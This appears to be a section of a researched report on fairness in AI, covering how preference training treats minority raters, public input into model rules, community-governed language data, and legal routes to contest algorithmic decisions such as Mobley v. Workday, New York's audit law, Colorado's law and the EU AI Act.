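Protecting the worst-off group works badly here because the chatbot has only two answers to choose from. If it could write "phone or email, whichever suits you", and each group was 70% as happy with that as with its favourite, the worst-off group would be more satisfied than with either single answer. The chatbot would still choose phoning if it maximised average satisfaction, because phoning averages 80%.

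Chakraborty and colleagues designed a method for this. A program estimates from each rater's choices which group they belong to, fits a reward to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the model to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest reward. In one experiment, most raters wanted cheerful film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote cheerful reviews and ignored length. These groups were artificial, though, and a program that sorts people by their choices may not find groups that matter socially.

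A very small group also provides little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lets all groups share part of the reward model, which raised the minority's average score even when it supplied only 1% of the data. In that test, the majority had the lower scores, so a rule that prioritises the worst-off group would have helped the majority. Someone must also decide which groups count. Few people would want the model to prioritise users who want racist jokes, even if those users were the least satisfied.

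### Changing the question

With more than two answers, a pooled reward doesn't always follow the majority. Halpern and colleagues show that, with enough data, it gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 55 raters rank phoning first, emailing second and waiting last, while 45 rank emailing first, waiting second and phoning last. Phoning wins 55% of its comparisons. Emailing wins 45% of its comparisons with phoning and all of those with waiting, an average of 72.5%, so it comes first. If waiting had not been an option, phoning would have won. A minority therefore does best when its favourite is most people's second choice, and the outcome depends partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

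Raters can only choose among answers that models have written, and those answers are often too similar. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) cites the Community Alignment Dataset as evidence that raters need varied answers. In the research behind the dataset, 15,000 people in five countries differed much more in their preferences than 21 leading models did in their answers.

Asking people to pick one winner may also make them seem to disagree more than they do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let raters accept as many answers as they liked, and across 321 decisions they most often accepted several. In the job example, most hearing raters would probably say that an email is fine too. Emailing might then get close to 100 approvals and phoning only 80. The study is small, but changing the question is easy and doesn't require knowing which group anyone belongs to.

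The choice of raters still matters. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, a site where developers hire people for small tasks, which found that 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Even if ten people from a perfectly representative pool rate an answer, there is a 60% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 5% of the population.

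### Asking the public for rules

A developer can also ask people what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 proposals and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. They trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

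About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine kinds of social group, and did about as well on language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the result as a sign that alignment could become more democratic.

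That is a fair reading, since the public's rules didn't make the model worse. But the experiment compared only two models, so it can't show which rules reduced the bias, and both models are now old. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and not globally representative, and that they made subjective decisions when they turned people's statements into principles.

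They also kept only statements with support across the main camps of opinion. This excluded both a proposal to put the common good before individual rights and its opposite. The method finds rules that most people can accept, which protects minorities from some majority demands. But it also prevents a minority from getting a rule that matters greatly to them if most other people oppose the rule.

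In 2025 OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some changes and rejected others. In both cases, the company chose the question and made the final decision.

### Communities that govern their own data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, made the final decisions about its speech recognition project itself. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading sentences in Māori. In ten days about 2,500 people supplied roughly 300 hours of speech, enough to train a speech recogniser with 86% accuracy. The station later reported 92%.

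The station looks after the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Organisations get access only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori people. When an American company offered to buy recordings, the station refused.

By 2020, Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, had drawn in more than 400 people from at least 20 countries, many without formal training in the field. They built translation benchmarks for over 30 languages, and speakers checked the output for about a third of them. Masakhane publishes much of its work openly, so a student in Lagos can use it without asking permission, but a large foreign company can also use it without any obligation to the speakers.

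Both projects show that speakers of a language with few digital resources can build useful tools without waiting for a big developer, but neither project can control what others collect from the web. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on Māori among other languages, and Te Hiku Media objected that it had done so without Māori consent.

### When inclusion doesn't help

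Being in the data can be dangerous. Longpre and colleagues point out that a community may not want to be represented in face recognition used for surveillance, such as the system planned for Zimbabwe. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Should AI Depict Marginalized Communities?* quotes William Agnew, an organiser of the group Queer in AI, who warns that automation could make it easier to expose people's sexuality or publish the former names of transgender people. Agnew wants anyone whose work appears online to be able to opt out. They would have to do so before training, because methods for removing information from a trained model are still unreliable.

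Participation also takes work, and the people who do it often get little for it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe data workers as undervalued and badly protected, and note that most people whose writing ends up in training data never agreed to it. The work also adds up when several companies ask the same disabled person for advice on accessibility.

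Institutions can also ask people for their views and then ignore them. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which separates consultation from real power. On the bottom step of the adapted ladder, people are only consumers who may fill in a survey. On the second, companies take some advice, and on the third, governments set rules. At the top, citizens control the data and oversee how institutions use AI. The public constitution sits near the second step and Te Hiku Media near the top. Amsterdam's advisory council had no power to stop the Smart Check pilot, and the city ran it despite the council's objections.

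Control by a community raises the question of who speaks for it. Harrison Apple, who founded a queer history project in Pittsburgh, told Carnegie Mellon University that "Community is deployed by whoever wields the word". The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues mostly agreed about whether a text sounded like a native speaker's, but they agreed no more often than chance about whether it reinforced a stereotype. All three had studied linguistics, so the wider community may be even more divided. A council of elders might also reject text that the community's younger or gay members would want a model to learn from. People who have adapted to having few options may ask for little, even when they hold real power over the data.

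Finally, better data don't change what an institution does with a model. Better data wouldn't have softened the repayment rule in the Dutch childcare scandal. If the deaf applicants get the chatbot they want, its advice will be to send an email, but an employer who only answers the phone still won't interview them.

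## Do audits, lawsuits and rights to contest decisions work?

The deaf applicant could ask for an interview in writing, but first she has to find out why nobody answered her email. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision needs notice that a program was involved, a reason they can check, a way to get a different outcome, and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

People drop out at each stage of contesting a decision. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 1,000 people. Half of them learn that a program was involved, a fifth of those complain, and half the complaints succeed, so 50 people get the decision reversed. A perfect appeals panel would raise this to 100, and so would telling everyone about the program. Either way, 900 people would still be wrongly rejected.

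### The same score, a different distance

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing things they can really change. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu put the idea in mathematical form in 2019. If a model gives a person with features x the score f(x), and approves anyone who scores at least t, then

cost of recourse = the smallest cost(a) for which f(x + a) ≥ t

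where a is a change the person is able to make. The cost can be in money, time or effort. Nobody can become younger, so a person whose score would rise enough only with a lower age has no recourse.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. Applicants get one point for every $200 of savings and five for each full year with the same employer. Two applicants each score 50.

| | Office worker | Agency worker |
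|---|---|---|
| Extra savings needed | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Amount she can save each month | $500 | $50 |
| Time to reach 60 points | 4 months | 40 months |

Two more years in the same job would also be enough, but the agency worker's contracts last only six months. A test that compared scores and decisions would show that the lender had treated the two women alike. If most agency workers belong to one ethnic group, members of that group will typically wait much longer for the same loan. The lender may also change its formula during those 40 months, so its advice is of little use unless the lender promises to honour it.

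Lenders object to disclosing the formula because people who know it will game it. The agency worker could borrow $2,000 from her brother for a day, which would raise her score without making her any better at repaying a loan. This is a good reason to score her average balance over six months, but a weaker reason to keep the formula secret, since secrecy also stops honest applicants from improving.

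Recourse leaves the model's rule in place. If a hiring model marks an applicant down for writing in African-American English, her easiest recourse is to write differently. That might get her an interview, but it makes her adapt to the model's bias. She would do better to contest the decision, which means asking someone to rule that it was wrong.

### Neutral rules with unequal results

A US court can rule against an employer even if nobody meant to discriminate. This doctrine, called disparate impact, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and two general tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and it couldn't show that these requirements measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court found them unlawful, and in 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

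An applicant has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would work as well with less effect on the group, if the employer refuses to adopt it. In a hiring case similar to that of the hospital algorithm, training the model on a better label might be such an alternative.

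The federal government has largely stopped helping people bring such cases. Chang describes the steps in *Algorithm as Agent*. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. That April, President Trump made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

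Trump argued that the disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race. It can, since an employer with no disparity has little to fear from a lawsuit. But an employer can also defend a rule that the job requires. Without the doctrine, nobody could challenge a useless rule that kept a group out by accident.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they have to find their own lawyers and evidence.

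### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. He also alleges that one job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

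In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. A single rejection proves almost nothing about an employer, but all 100 rejections involved Workday. But federal discrimination law covers only employers, employment agencies and agents of employers, and Workday said it was just a software vendor.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But it could be an agent if employers had handed over part of their hiring to it. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40. The company that makes the spreadsheet isn't responsible, because its product plays no part in the choice.

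Lin also imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't be guilty of intentional discrimination, because they wouldn't know about it, and if the vendor couldn't be an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable. This is a strong argument for the theory that vendors can be agents, because otherwise employers and vendors could each blame the other.

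Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted unequal results. At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the software was biased.

Chang thinks the theory will survive the federal retreat because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute, not on the EEOC's guidance. But an agent normally works under someone's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's rules. Chang replies that employers keep the right to switch features off, overrule individual results or end the contract.

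In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have done so. One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said it didn't recommend anyone. Lin found that hard to reconcile with Workday's own description of the tool, and ruled that a tool could be part of a decision even if it didn't reject anyone automatically.

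The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling by another judge, Laurel Beeler. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data used to test its tools for bias and had used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the test data. Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' records of applicants. But it had to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

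Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that legal privilege protects the results. This protection may encourage companies to test, because they needn't fear that an opponent in a lawsuit will use the results. But it also lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while the people it may have harmed can't see what it found.

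On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that claims against Workday under California's anti-discrimination law could proceed. Workday had objected that the law didn't cover people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin answered that Workday allegedly built and ran the tools from its California headquarters, and could be directly liable for its own part in the decisions. The ruling matters to other AI vendors too, since many are based in the state.

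Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in a person's work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. Workday says the claims are false and its tools consider only qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

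The latest dispute is about whether people can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that each employer chose its own settings and made its own decisions. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. Workday adds that plaintiffs described the same rejection or silence from nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on a disputed feature as from 112 that had.

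As the last point suggests, a rejection through Workday's website may not have been caused by the AI. But that doesn't rule out bias in the software, because most people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have had little success with any employer, whether or not it used the AI. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at employers that used the AI and at those that didn't. This would require the applicants' ages, or estimates of them, perhaps from graduation years.

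Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she splits up the age group, each member will have to sue alone, and few people can afford an expert to analyse an algorithm over one lost job. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage any group, whether they scored the people who joined the suit, or whether Workday really acted as an agent.

### New York City's hiring audits

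A law that requires audits could produce this evidence before anyone sues. New York City has enforced one, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

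The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a low ratio doesn't have to change anything.

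The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it couldn't have tested two of Mobley's three claims. It also doesn't check whether the tool picks good candidates. Auditors can pool data from several employers, which can hide bias. In this invented example, each employer has the same number of male and female applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
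| Employer Y | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could mean that an employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or used no such tool. An outsider can't tell which, so the law is very hard to enforce from outside.

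The city hasn't enforced the law well either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Audits seem to have improved some systems. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their test of face-analysis services, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated it for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies named in the first test had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The companies weren't chosen at random, and some might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that publicity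 helped.

Those researchers chose the test themselves, ran it without permission and named the companies. In New York, by contrast, the employer hires the auditor and decides whether it needs one. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm also worked on a fix after outsiders measured the bias, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its own pilot. So audits have led to change when the results reached people who could act on them and had a reason to. There is little sign so far that New York's law has had this effect.

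### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent bias

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also drops the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

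Colorado's new law focuses on the rejected person. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists the main rights. Companies must tell people before they use automated technology in a decision about a job, home, loan, insurance, health care, education or public service. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

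On paper, this supplies all four things a rejected person needs, but an individual explanation rarely reveals a pattern. A woman who learns that the program rated her experience as "low" can't tell whether it underrates women's experience in general. The old law would have required the company to look for such patterns, whereas the new one mostly depends on her complaining. She can't sue under it, because only the attorney general can enforce it, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

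Whether an employer is covered depends largely on when a program "materially influences" a decision. If a recruiter says she glanced at a score and then ignored it, a strict definition might exempt the employer, even though recruiters can feel in control while they follow the software. The attorney general's office has asked for views on both a low and a high threshold.

Businesses worry about the cost of compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado hasn't estimated this cost and asks for at least a year after the final rules appear. The state has said it will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber points out that this promise isn't binding. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

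Colorado's AI law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that xAI's lawsuit had put enforcement on hold. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the January date on 20 November, and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. Connecticut has taken a simpler approach. Since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

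### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts more of the burden on companies. It counts systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness or help to decide who gets public benefits, among other uses. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can overrule them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity if they can't find and correct bias any other way. This helps because a company can't measure gaps between groups it hasn't recorded.

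Organisations that use such systems must assign trained people to oversee them and tell the people affected that the systems are in use. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to evaluate credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A person harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. For most of these uses, though, developers certify their own compliance, so the Act shares one of the weaknesses of New York's law.

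These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, and Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026. So there is no record yet of how well the duties work.

### Do people contest decisions?

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a related right to ask for human intervention in a significant decision made entirely by computer, and to contest the result. A company can try to avoid this by having an employee approve every automated decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court rejected that defence from Uber, which had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which most rejected job applicants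 lack.

Figures on how often people contest automated decisions are scarce, but American health insurance offers a rough guide. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of private Medicare plans' refusals of treatment requests. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. This means that about 10 of every 100 refusals were reversed at least in part, out of about 12 that were appealed.

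Both people and software made these refusals, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. Even so, many of the other 88 might have won. People turned down for a job seem even less likely to complain, judging by the two complaints in New York. They often don't know that an employer used AI, and they have no doctor to argue for them.

Reviewing more complaints costs money. If a firm rejects 10,000 applicants a month, 2% of them ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the firm needs 50 hours of staff time a month. If chatbots make it easy to complain and half of the rejected applicants ask, it needs 1,250 hours. The firm would then be tempted to let another program do the reviews or to have staff approve the original results without reading the applications.

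Reviews can also reveal bias in the program if the firm records how many people in each group ask for one and how many succeed. If older applicants won their appeals twice as often as younger ones, the firm would have good reason to examine the program, which would also help people who never complained.
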